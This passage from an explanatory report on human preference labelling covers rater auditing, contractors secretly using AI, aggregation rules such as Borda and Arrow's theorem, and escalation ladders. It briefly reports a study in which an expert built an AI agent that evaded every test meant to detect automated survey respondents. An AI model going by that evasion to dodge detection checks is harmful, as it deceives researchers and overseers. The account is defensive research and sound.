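| Solver and auditor, fixed right-or-wrong reward | 60.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best alternative. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, incorrect programs fell from 84.0% with the fixed right-or-wrong reward to 56.75%, a 32% reduction. Much of that reduction came from the solver abstaining far more often. It also solved fewer problems overall, and the outcomes were worth less on the researchers' own scale.

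Each method also had only one training run, so luck may account for some of the gap. The experiment still shows that the choice of rewards can matter more than adding an auditor, since both fixed schemes had an auditor and barely improved. A more direct test of the inspection game would be to freeze the rewards once the solver had become reliable and see whether auditing declined, and then reliability. Health answers would be much harder to audit this way, because no program can test an answer about ibuprofen by running it.

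### Contractors who used AI

Human raters can also hand their work to an AI. On 22 September 2026, 404 Media published an investigation by Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Cox saw internal documents and spoke to three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits this and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it.

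The reviewers who check other contractors' work may not use AI either, even for translation or grammar. A document also bars them from using AI detectors such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, excessive dashes and very fast work. They must judge the overall pattern and not tell contractors what raised suspicion, because that would help people hide their AI use.

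A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters.

It is reasonable to doubt that one rater acting alone could do much damage. On an ordinary pair with three raters, replacing a careful rater with one who reverses every judgement cuts the majority's accuracy from 84.4% to 65.6%. If 1% of raters did this, about 3% of pairs would include one, and overall accuracy would fall by roughly half a percentage point. A consistent saboteur is also easy to find, because the Dawid-Skene method would estimate their accuracy at about 25% and count their votes in reverse. Someone who sabotages only a third of their work is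 much harder to identify, because they look like a mediocre rater.

The investigation establishes that an OpenAI project had rules against AI use, and gives credible accounts of contractors breaking such rules and losing work. It can't establish how common AI use or sabotage is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% or 20%. The number of removals depends on how hard reviewers look, and some of the people removed may have been innocent. The one saboteur is an anonymous source, and Cox doesn't tie the sabotage to OpenAI.

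### How often crowd workers use AI

Better figures exist for online research, although they cover surveys and experiments rather than training labels. The most direct come from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with 712,930 submissions they made on Prolific between December 2022 and February 2026. Participants used ChatGPT to help with 1.0% of these submissions, and the rate did not detectably rise over the period.

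| Study | Evidence of AI use | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Chat history shows help with a response | 1.0% of submissions | Not studied |
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting it | 8% of people | 83.7% of people |
| Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 6.0% of people | 41.0% of people |

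Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by Zhang and colleagues, tested for software that completes a whole survey by itself, while the other two studies tested for people who consult a chatbot. Xu and Malkin had only about 50 people per platform and could not confirm their suspicions. Looser signals give much higher numbers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people copy text for many reasons.

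The 1% figure may be too low, because three-quarters of the people who shared their histories also used other AI services. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the study included only weekly ChatGPT users. It is also an average over people who behave very differently. More than two-thirds of the 408 participants had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but the 5% who used it most accounted for 64% of all assisted work. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%. A developer therefore learns more by collecting evidence about each rater across many tasks than by judging tasks one at a time.

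Prolific's optional detector examines only written answers, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed responses. Comparing two answers produces this kind of response, so if a rater asks a chatbot which ibuprofen answer is better and clicks on its choice, the detector has no text to examine.

Breaking rules against AI use also had no visible consequences. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions clearly prohibited AI, they paid for all 60 submissions on which they had made a decision. In terms of the inspection game, the penalty was zero, so no amount of checking could deter anyone.

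Xu and Malkin tried two ways of preventing AI use. Asking Prolific participants not to use it reduced suspected use from 8% (only four people) to none. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and some people switched to very low-quality answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, which now made up 29.4% of responses.

### Why a detector needs a human baseline

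OpenAI's contractors may have good reason to avoid detectors. Zhang and colleagues gave twelve tests for AI agents to 211 people in person. Some tests wrongly flagged more than 16% of them as AI. The best five tests together wrongly flagged 2.4% and caught every commercial agent that worked without human help.

Even that can be too inaccurate for deciding whom to dismiss. Suppose 1% of raters use AI, and a detector catches all of them but wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest. Among 10,000 raters, it flags 100 who used AI and about 238 who didn't, so about seven in ten of the flagged raters did nothing wrong. A flag can justify a closer look at someone's work, but it shouldn't be the only reason for ending their contract.

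Reviewers' impressions need the same kind of test. Speed may be a poor sign of AI use. The respondents Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for everyone else, although the difference could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues' results support keeping the tests secret. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that evaded every one tried on it. Running the agent cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1, so cheating was unprofitable there. The agent took 22.5 minutes, which would earn $18.75 at $50 an hour, so better-paid rating work might not have this protection. But secrecy makes it hard for an honest rater to answer an accusation of cheating. A separate reviewer who can see the evidence could hear appeals without revealing the tests to everyone.

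### Who checks the auditors

Auditors who rarely find faults become more likely to miss them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage scans for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only one scan in a hundred did. Auditors could likewise miss more faults when few ratings contain them, which also weakens their financial incentive to look.

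Planted faults help with both problems. The developer mixes labels it knows to be wrong into the work auditors check. If an auditor finds 20 of 40 planted faults, their catch rate is about 50%. If they also find 10 real faults among 500 ordinary labels, the true number is probably nearer 20. With the $50 bonus from the inspection game, planting faults in just over 4% of the audited tasks makes careful checking worthwhile even when no rater shirks. The planted faults must be hard to tell from real ones, or auditors will learn to look only for the planted ones.

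Auditors also miss faults because they defer to raters. An auditor who sees that a pharmacist has already approved an answer may accept the label without much thought. Suppose an auditor would catch 90% of shirking when judging alone, but a third of the time accepts the original label without reading the answers. The catch rate falls to 60%, and the developer has to check 8.3% of tasks instead of 5.6% to deter shirking. Hiding the label until the auditor has judged the pair is cheaper than checking more tasks, but it won't help if the auditor shares the rater's blind spot, as a lay auditor would on pairs with the persuasive flaw.

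Auditors may also have reasons to keep quiet. A vendor that supplies the raters and checks their work has to report its own failures to its customer. Individual auditors can face a similar temptation. If being caught costs a rater $20 and the auditor's bonus for a catch is only $10, both gain if the rater pays the auditor $15 to say nothing. Agarwal and colleagues cite the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, who proposed rewarding enforcers enough to make collusion unattractive. A $50 bonus would rule out the bribe in this example, but raising the rater's penalty to $60 would make one possible again.

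Accountants handle such conflicts by separating duties, so that nobody approves their own work. For the health comparisons, the developer could draw the audit sample itself and send it to pharmacists at a different firm, who wouldn't know which vendor or rater supplied each label. Someone outside both firms should re-judge some of the labels that the auditors passed, because checking only the rejected ones would never expose an auditor who approves everything. The manager responsible for meeting the labelling deadline should not also decide whether a batch fails.

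### Outside checks

The data-governance duties in Article 10 of the EU AI Act come closest to regulating this work. They cover annotation and labelling for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, which seems to include human comparisons. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. But Article 10 does not specify a minimum level of agreement between raters or how many labels to audit.

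An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk, though a health assistant that counts as a medical device could be. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models have a separate duty to document where their training data came from and how they curated it. A regulator could use that duty to ask about raters, but a description of a labelling process is much weaker evidence than a check of the labels.

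If audits under Illinois's SB 315 compare a developer's conduct with its published safety commitments, they cover rating work only where those commitments mention it. A developer could then pass without anyone rechecking the comparisons its raters made.

The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026 could get closer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators who only test finished models would not see the feedback process. To audit it, they would need to draw their own sample of labels, see the version of the standard used for each one and send the cases to experts of their choice. Having outside pharmacists re-judge 59 pairs from the health comparisons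 would cost $590.

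## Combining judgements that disagree

Careful raters will still disagree after an auditor has removed the careless work. Suppose someone with a serious illness asks the health assistant how long people with it usually live. The assistant writes three accurate answers. Answer A gives the survival figures plainly, answer B gives the same figures with context and some comfort, and answer C leaves them out and suggests talking to the doctor. 60% of the raters value candour and rank A first, B second and C last. The other 40% want a gentler reply and rank B first, C second and A last. No expert can say which group is right, but the developer still has to turn both rankings into a reward.

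### Why raters disagree

The right way for a developer to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. More raters help if the cause is random error, and an expert helps if some raters lack knowledge. If the prompt has two reasonable readings, the assistant may need to ask the user which one they meant. If raters want different things, somebody has to decide how much each preference counts. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly sorts causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotators, and points out that a model can learn only the systematic part of the variation.

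In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how common the different causes of disagreement are. They used the individual labels from MultiPref, which Jha also used and which has four raters per pair, and from HelpSteer2, which has three to five. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

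| Likely cause | Share of diverging pairs, MultiPref | Share of diverging pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people like, not from mistakes. The rate of disagreement alone can't establish this, because four raters who each independently picked the better answer 75% of the time would split on 68% of pairs through random error. The conclusion therefore depends on how the researchers judged the causes, and they agreed with each other only moderately about those (kappa of about 0.6). They also could count only the errors they noticed. Someone who has never heard of lisinopril would probably attribute a disagreement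 over the ibuprofen answers to tone, so the true share of errors could be higher on specialist questions.

A developer can check its own data more directly by showing raters the same pair again weeks later. If they often reverse their choices, much of the disagreement is random error. If they repeat their choices and give different reasons from one another, an expert can check whether any of the reasons rest on a false claim.

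### The voting rule inside a reward model

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when a developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. In the survival question, the hidden context is whether a rater prefers candour or gentleness.

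When raters rank three answers, the Borda rule gives an answer two points for each first-place ranking and one point for each second-place ranking.

| Answer | Points from the 60 who value candour | Points from the 40 who want gentleness | Total per 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain figures) | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B (figures with comfort) | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C (no figures) | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins overall, even though 60% of raters prefer A to B, because everyone prefers B to C. If raters compare every pair equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

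Bradley-Terry fitting produces the same order because it adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, so the answer that wins most often gets the highest score. Here the model scores B about 0.31 above A and predicts that 57.6% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% do. No set of scores can reproduce all three results, and fitting the comparisons with C makes the prediction for A against B less accurate.

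The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly, and a model that can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

B may well be the best answer to give, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this tendency to favour compromise as characteristic of the Borda rule. The classic criticism is that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The problem for designers is that the rule came with the fitting method, and that routine decisions about data can change the result.

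One such decision is whether to reduce each pair to a majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues say many prominent projects do this. With enough raters, it replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win. A beats both B and C, so A comes first. But with only three raters per pair, a majority prefers A to B just 64.8% of the time. A wins 64.8% of its comparisons and B wins 67.6%, so B still comes first. With five raters per pair, A wins 68.3% and B wins 65.9%, so A comes first. A developer that buys two more judgements per pair to reduce noise would therefore switch the assistant from the comforting answer, B, to the blunt one, A.

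Paraphrases can also change the winner. Suppose the assistant generates four wordings of A, one of B and one of C, and raters see no difference between the wordings of A. Each wording of A now wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A overtakes B even though people's preferences haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. It requires a measure of similarity, and with a poor one, "you can take ibuprofen" and "you can't take ibuprofen" might count as near-duplicates.

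### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking and meet all of these conditions:

- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- **Independence:** the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
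- **No dictator:** no single person's ranking always decides the result.

Fitting a reward model breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the model's ranking of two answers can depend on whether a third is in the data. For example, if raters prefer answer A to answer B by 60% to 40% and never see answer C, the model ranks A above B. Adding comparisons with C can reverse that ranking, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B.

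Under the theorem, every rule gives up at least one of the four conditions, but giving up some does less harm than giving up others. The theorem still allows some rules to be better than others, and a developer to combine preferences sensibly. Arrow's first condition, for example, is demanding. If raters' views line up along one dimension, such as how gentle an answer should be, majority voting gives a consistent ranking, as it does for the survival question, where it ranks A first, then B, then C.

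The theorem also applies only to rankings. Raters who score answers from one to seven also show how strongly they feel, which a rule can use if the designer assumes that one person's six means the same as another's. Independence matters less when the disagreement is about facts, because a rater's opinion of C can be evidence of how well that rater judges A and B. An and Du (2026) add in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that guarantees in classical voting theory are usually about the worst case and don't account for how real data are distributed.

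### When everyone prefers the lower-scoring answer

An actual reward model has to score new answers too, so it calculates scores from features that many answers share and cannot set each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can also break unanimity in linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

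A simplified version of their proof uses two features, warmth and detail. One answer scores 2 for warmth and 1 for detail, another scores 1 on both, and a third scores 0 on both. Most raters like warmth and care even more about detail, so they rank the answers in that order. The rest dislike warmth and don't care about detail, so they rank the answers in reverse. The model can fit all these choices about as well as possible with a positive weight on warmth and almost none on detail.

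Now add a near-copy of the third answer with slightly less warmth and slightly more detail. Everyone prefers the copy. The majority likes the extra detail, and the minority likes the reduced warmth. But the model has learned to reward warmth and ignore detail, so it scores the copy lower. (In the full proof, all three answers have near-copies.)

The same models also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a model to produce the ranking that has majority support on every pair, if one exists and the model can produce it. Training on majority labels restores this property. But Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only which side has the majority must sometimes violate unanimity, because it cannot distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow majority.

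They propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that the model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a related algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than linear Bradley-Terry fitting did, on both synthetic and real preferences.

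Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, so they don't show how often the failure happens in a large reward model. Such models usually learn their features along with the weights, though Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that the problem extends beyond linear models. A developer can measure the problem with little effort by setting aside pairs on which every rater agreed and counting how many the reward model reverses.

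### What a choice leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant that learns from its customers whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of customers with high incomes, who find it a nuisance, and 50 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant is worth 9.2 on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that leave it out.

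Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value a developer can lose in this way. They suppose that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. People choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a number *d*, which measures how decisive they are. *Distortion* is the average value of the best possible policy divided by the average value of the one the method produces, in the worst case. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

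(d/2) × (1 + e^(−d)) / (1 − e^(−d))

once there are many possible answers. For the Borda rule, they prove only that distortion never exceeds the square of this number. The table converts both results into the share of the best achievable value that a method can promise.

| Decisiveness *d* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Most that any method can guarantee | Proven guarantee for the Borda rule |
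|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 76% | 58% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% | 16% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 20% | 4% |

More decisive raters make the problem worse because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel. A rater who always picks the better answer makes the same choice whether the difference is tiny or enormous.

The proof relies on a case like the Pell Grant. Suppose *d* is 5 and one person in 50 values a particular answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. Everyone else values that answer at 0 and the others at about 0.008. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority rejects it slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits 50–50. No method can find the special answer from these comparisons, although its average value is 2.5 times that of any other.

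In RLHF, the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point can make distortion grow exponentially with *d* if the answers in the comparison data differ greatly from those the assistant tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large distortion gets when the two match, but the result is a reason to collect comparisons on the current model's own answers.

These figures describe the worst case, and results for a typical prompt should be much better. Part of the problem comes from treating each comparison as if it came from a different person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each type is. They add that the time a rater takes to choose may indicate strength of preference. Hired raters each judge hundreds of pairs, so a developer can use such methods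 if it stores a rater's ID with every label. Many public datasets keep only the combined label.

### Raters who try to steer the model

The schemes in the section on pay reward raters for reporting what they believe, but they do little about raters who care what the finished assistant says. In the survival question, the candid majority prefers A but gets B if it answers honestly. If all 60% pretend to rank B last, A still has 120 points, but B falls to 80 and C rises to 100, so A wins. Golden questions cannot expose the lie, because somebody could honestly prefer C to B.

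The other 40% can respond by pretending to rank C first, with B second and A last. C now has 140 points, A has 120 and B has 40. The assistant learns to leave out the survival figures, although every rater prefers B to C.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that methods designed for diverse raters have the same weakness. In one example, the first rater cares only about warmth and the second only about detail. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail. A developer who adds up the two raters' values picks the balanced answer. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like warmth, detail cancels out of the total and the warm answer wins. The first rater gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5. In the worst case, one rater who lies like this can leave the group with almost none of the value it could have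 had.

A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. A theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed outcomes. According to the paper, no strategyproof method with *k* raters can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best achievable value, or 3.3% for 30 raters.

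The paper's algorithm avoids this limit, but it requires extra assumptions and leaves raters a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate reward model to each rater and takes the median weight on each feature. If five raters want warmth levels of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, both the mean and the median are 5. If the rater who wants 6 claims to want 10, the mean rises to 5.8 and the median stays at 5. Because each rater's weights are uncertain, the algorithm chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

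The gain from lying shrinks as each rater labels more pairs, and if the number of raters also grows, the resulting policy approaches the best one. But this requires that the assistant can adjust every feature independently, which is often unrealistic, since more detailed answers are usually longer. Each rater's pairs must also cover the whole range of possible behaviour.

A contractor paid per judgement has little reason to plan any of this. The risk is greater when people know their votes shape a product they use, as with thumbs-up buttons or public consultations on political content, and when a group can coordinate.

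### Choosing a different rule

| Procedure | Result for the survival question | On questions of fact | On questions of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, all labels kept | B | Good if most raters are right | Favours compromises |
| Majority vote among many raters first | A | Good if most raters are right | The minority always loses |
| Weights for accuracy or confidence | Depends on weights that have no meaning here | Good if the developer tests the weights | Unsuitable |
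| Weights to match the users | A if over two-thirds of users want candour, otherwise B | No benefit | Good if the raters are unrepresentative |
| A reward model for each group | A for one group, B for the other | Dangerous | Good if the assistant can tell what a user wants |
| A lottery over answers | A every time | Unsuitable | Useful when majorities go in circles |
| Discussion, then a second vote | Depends on the discussion | Good if one rater has evidence | Can clarify a split without ending it |

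When raters can give only two possible answers, the majority and the median are the same. When they give scores, using the median reduces the influence of a single eccentric or dishonest rater, but also that of a single well-informed rater who disagrees with the others. If three people rate an answer's safety at 7, 7 and 1 out of 7, the median is 7 and the mean is 5. A developer that uses the median for safety scores should therefore have someone look at a score like the 1 before discarding it.

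Accuracy weights suit factual questions. Dawid and Skene's method can estimate them without an answer key, but on the survival question it would treat the 40% who want gentleness as inaccurate and discount their votes. Confidence weights have the advantage that they can change from one pair to the next, as a rater's certainty does. Suppose a rater who looked up the ibuprofen interaction is 95% sure of the correct answer, and two others are each 70% sure of the reassuring one. If the developer multiplies the odds, the correct answer wins by 19 to 5.4. If the reassuring answer's fluency makes the other two 90% sure, it wins by 81 to 19.

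In 2012, the psychologist Asher Koriat tested a related rule, which takes the answer of the more confident of two people. The rule improved accuracy on questions that most people got right, but reduced it on questions that most people got wrong. A developer should therefore use golden questions, including some with persuasive wrong answers, to check how often a rater is right when they claim to be 90% sure.

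Population weights correct for a pool of raters that does not resemble the users. If people over 75 make up 2% of raters and 20% of users, each of their labels gets a weight of 10. 10,000 weighted comparisons then give about the same statistical precision as 3,800 unweighted ones, and any mistake by an older rater counts ten times. Recruiting more older raters is better if the budget allows. Age may also be a poor predictor of what someone wants. Ali and colleagues found wide disagreement within each demographic group.

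### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer can also keep separate rankings instead of combining them into one. The usual method, according to Halpern and colleagues, is to cluster raters by demographics or by their pattern of choices and fit a reward model to each cluster. The assistant can then show several answers, give each group's preferred answer in proportion to the group's size, or choose one answer to suit the user's request. Someone who asks for the survival figures "straight" would get A, and someone who sounds frightened might get B.

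In MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), the assistant instead learns to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that this raised the win rate for minority groups by more than 33% over ordinary RLHF, without loss to the majority. But much of the evidence for such methods comes from simulated disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers in earlier work chose which features people would disagree about and how often. The gains may be smaller with real raters, whose groups are harder to identify.

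Separate rewards are a bad way to handle factual disagreement. Lay raters who prefer the reassuring ibuprofen answer could form a cluster, and the assistant would learn to give that answer to similar users. Personalising rewards to individuals increases this risk, and Halpern and colleagues also warn that it could reinforce people's existing views. For the health assistant, the developer could use one reward for medical content and vary only the reward for tone.

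Siththaranjan and colleagues' method does not require the developer to identify groups. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one, and a wide range indicates that some hidden difference affects the choices. They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which half the labels record which answer was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. The combined data did not show which question each rater had answered. The researchers checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around a model's safety training.

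| Labels used | Score used | Prefers the harmful answer | Correct on ordinary helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Low end of the predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Using the low end of the range penalises answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. This roughly halved the rate compared with the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two percentage points. Predicting a range did not help by itself, since the model's average scores did worse than a single score. The researchers measured what the reward models preferred, not what an assistant trained on them would say.

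Using the low end of the ratings makes sense for safety, where one rater's strong objection may point to a real danger. It makes less sense for taste, because a small group that hates a style could remove it for everyone.

### Lotteries

Majorities can contradict one another. Suppose a third of raters rank the three survival answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Any ranking therefore contradicts the preference of two-thirds of the raters on at least one pair.

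A *maximal lottery* avoids an arbitrary choice by picking an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other answer or mixture of answers would beat the lottery in an average vote. Here it gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea in training. The model competes against alternative versions of itself, and its reward is the chance that raters prefer its answer to the opponent's. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible distortion guarantee, even with the penalty for straying from the starting model.

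The lottery does not share answers fairly between groups. With the original 60–40 split, A beats both rivals, so the lottery picks A every time and the gentler 40% never get the answer they prefer. It is also a poor way to settle factual questions, because it could randomly select dangerous advice about ibuprofen.

### Discussion before a second vote

Every rule so far counts raters' judgements without changing them, but discussion can change them by letting one rater share what they know with the others. On 38.4% of the health pairs with the persuasive flaw, two of the three lay raters outvote the one who is right. With discussion, the majority would be right on 48.8% of the flawed pairs if a single correct rater could always convince the other two, and would still be right on only 10.4% if the other two always prevailed.

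A five-minute discussion among three raters, each paid $15 an hour, costs $3.75 a pair. About 5,540 of the 10,000 pairs produce a split vote, so discussing all of them would cost roughly $21,000. Even if a correct rater always persuaded the others, discussion would not help with the 51.2% of flawed pairs on which all three raters are wrong, because they already agree.

Experiments on general-knowledge questions suggest that discussion can help. In a 2018 study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues, more than 5,000 people made estimates alone and then in groups of five. The average of just four group answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. But an earlier experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) found that when people only saw one another's estimates, their answers grew more alike without becoming more accurate. Raters should therefore vote alone first, exchange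 reasons and sources instead of vote totals, and then vote again. The developer should keep both sets of votes, because only the first is independent.

Discussion may not produce agreement on the survival question, and a designer should not push for it. But discussion could reveal that the two groups pictured different patients. The raters might then agree that the assistant should first ask how much the person wants to know, which none of the three answers does.

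### Is averaging good enough?

Many developers fit one reward model to everyone's labels, often with good results. There is some theoretical support for this: Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same way, like independent noise from one common distribution. Raters who are merely tired or inconsistent may come close to meeting this condition. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree, and the most alarming theorems concern cases constructed to be difficult.

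Giving more weight to strong feelings is also not necessarily an improvement. Averaging neglects the low-income students who badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The main evidence against averaging is that reward models score one answer well above another even when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie. An assistant trained on such a model is rewarded almost as much for taking one side of a real dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers. Training on every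 rater's label instead of the combined one did not solve the problem, but a model that predicted a distribution of scores was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones.

AI judges make a similar mistake when they evaluate finished models. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner on disputed prompts, and so mark down models that ask for clarification or refuse an unsafe request. A developer that tests its models with these judges could wrongly conclude that averaging worked well, because the judges have the same fault.

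The health developer could spend about $12,000 to find out how much the choice of rule matters. Ten raters would each compare all three pairs among three answers to each of 200 prompts, at $2 a judgement. The developer could then rank the answers using all the labels, then using the majority label for each pair, then using each group's labels separately, and count the prompts on which the top answer changes. The simplest rule will do for prompts where the top answer stays the same. For the rest, someone should read the answers and decide whether the raters disagree about a fact, the meaning of the prompt or what a good answer is.

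## Escalating hard and dangerous cases

Some disagreements need a judge with more expertise, time or authority, and so do some cases on which everyone agrees. Passing a case to such a judge is called *escalation*. The health developer can't afford to have a pharmacist read every answer, so it needs rules for what triggers escalation, how long the next judge has, what that judge writes down and who can reverse the decision.

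### A ladder for the health answers

One possible ladder for the health developer looks like this:

| Who decides | What brings a case here | Time limit | Record | Who may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rater | Every case starts here | Seconds | Verdict, confidence, model version | Ordinary raters or a specialist |
| Three ordinary raters | The AI rater has low confidence about tone or clarity | One day | Each vote and its reason | A specialist |
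| Specialist | Raters split over a fact, the question mentions a medicine, or a rater flags a danger | Two days, or four hours for a danger | Verdict, sources consulted, clause applied | The panel |
| Adjudicating panel | Specialists disagree, the standard has a gap, or a rater appeals | One week | Ruling, reasons, dissents, cases it covers | The standard's drafters, by rewriting it |
| Person able to halt training or release | The panel finds a repeated danger, or a specialist reports an urgent one | One hour to pause, two days to decide | Evidence, decision, reasons | The chief executive, in writing |

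A case can skip steps. The ibuprofen question should go straight to a pharmacist because it mentions a medicine, however confident the AI rater is. Low confidence and disagreement identify cases that judges find hard, while subject matter and raters' flags can also catch cases that only look easy. OpenAI's Project Lily uses both subject matter and flags. Cox reports that its guide tells reviewers to escalate safety concerns and personal information.

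Every time limit needs a default for when it runs out. If no pharmacist has answered after two days, the developer should leave the pair out of the training data rather than use the AI rater's verdict. Losing one comparison does little harm, while a wrong one helps to teach the flaw. The default for a release should be to wait.

The person at the top of the escalation chain stops a whole process rather than labelling a pair of responses. Stopping should be easier than restarting, so this person can pause training alone, but resuming it requires both this person and the panel to agree. This person shouldn't also be responsible for the launch date.

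### What routing saves

Suppose the AI rater is confident on 70% of the 10,000 health cases, and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. Pharmacists now earn $20 a case, twice the earlier rate, which gives them time to look things up and be right 97% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume uncertain cases skip the ordinary raters.

| Plan | Cost per case | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
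| AI rater alone | Under 1 cent | 86.0% |
| Pharmacists on a random 30% | $6 | 89.3% |
| Pharmacists on the uncertain 30% | $6 | 95.6% |
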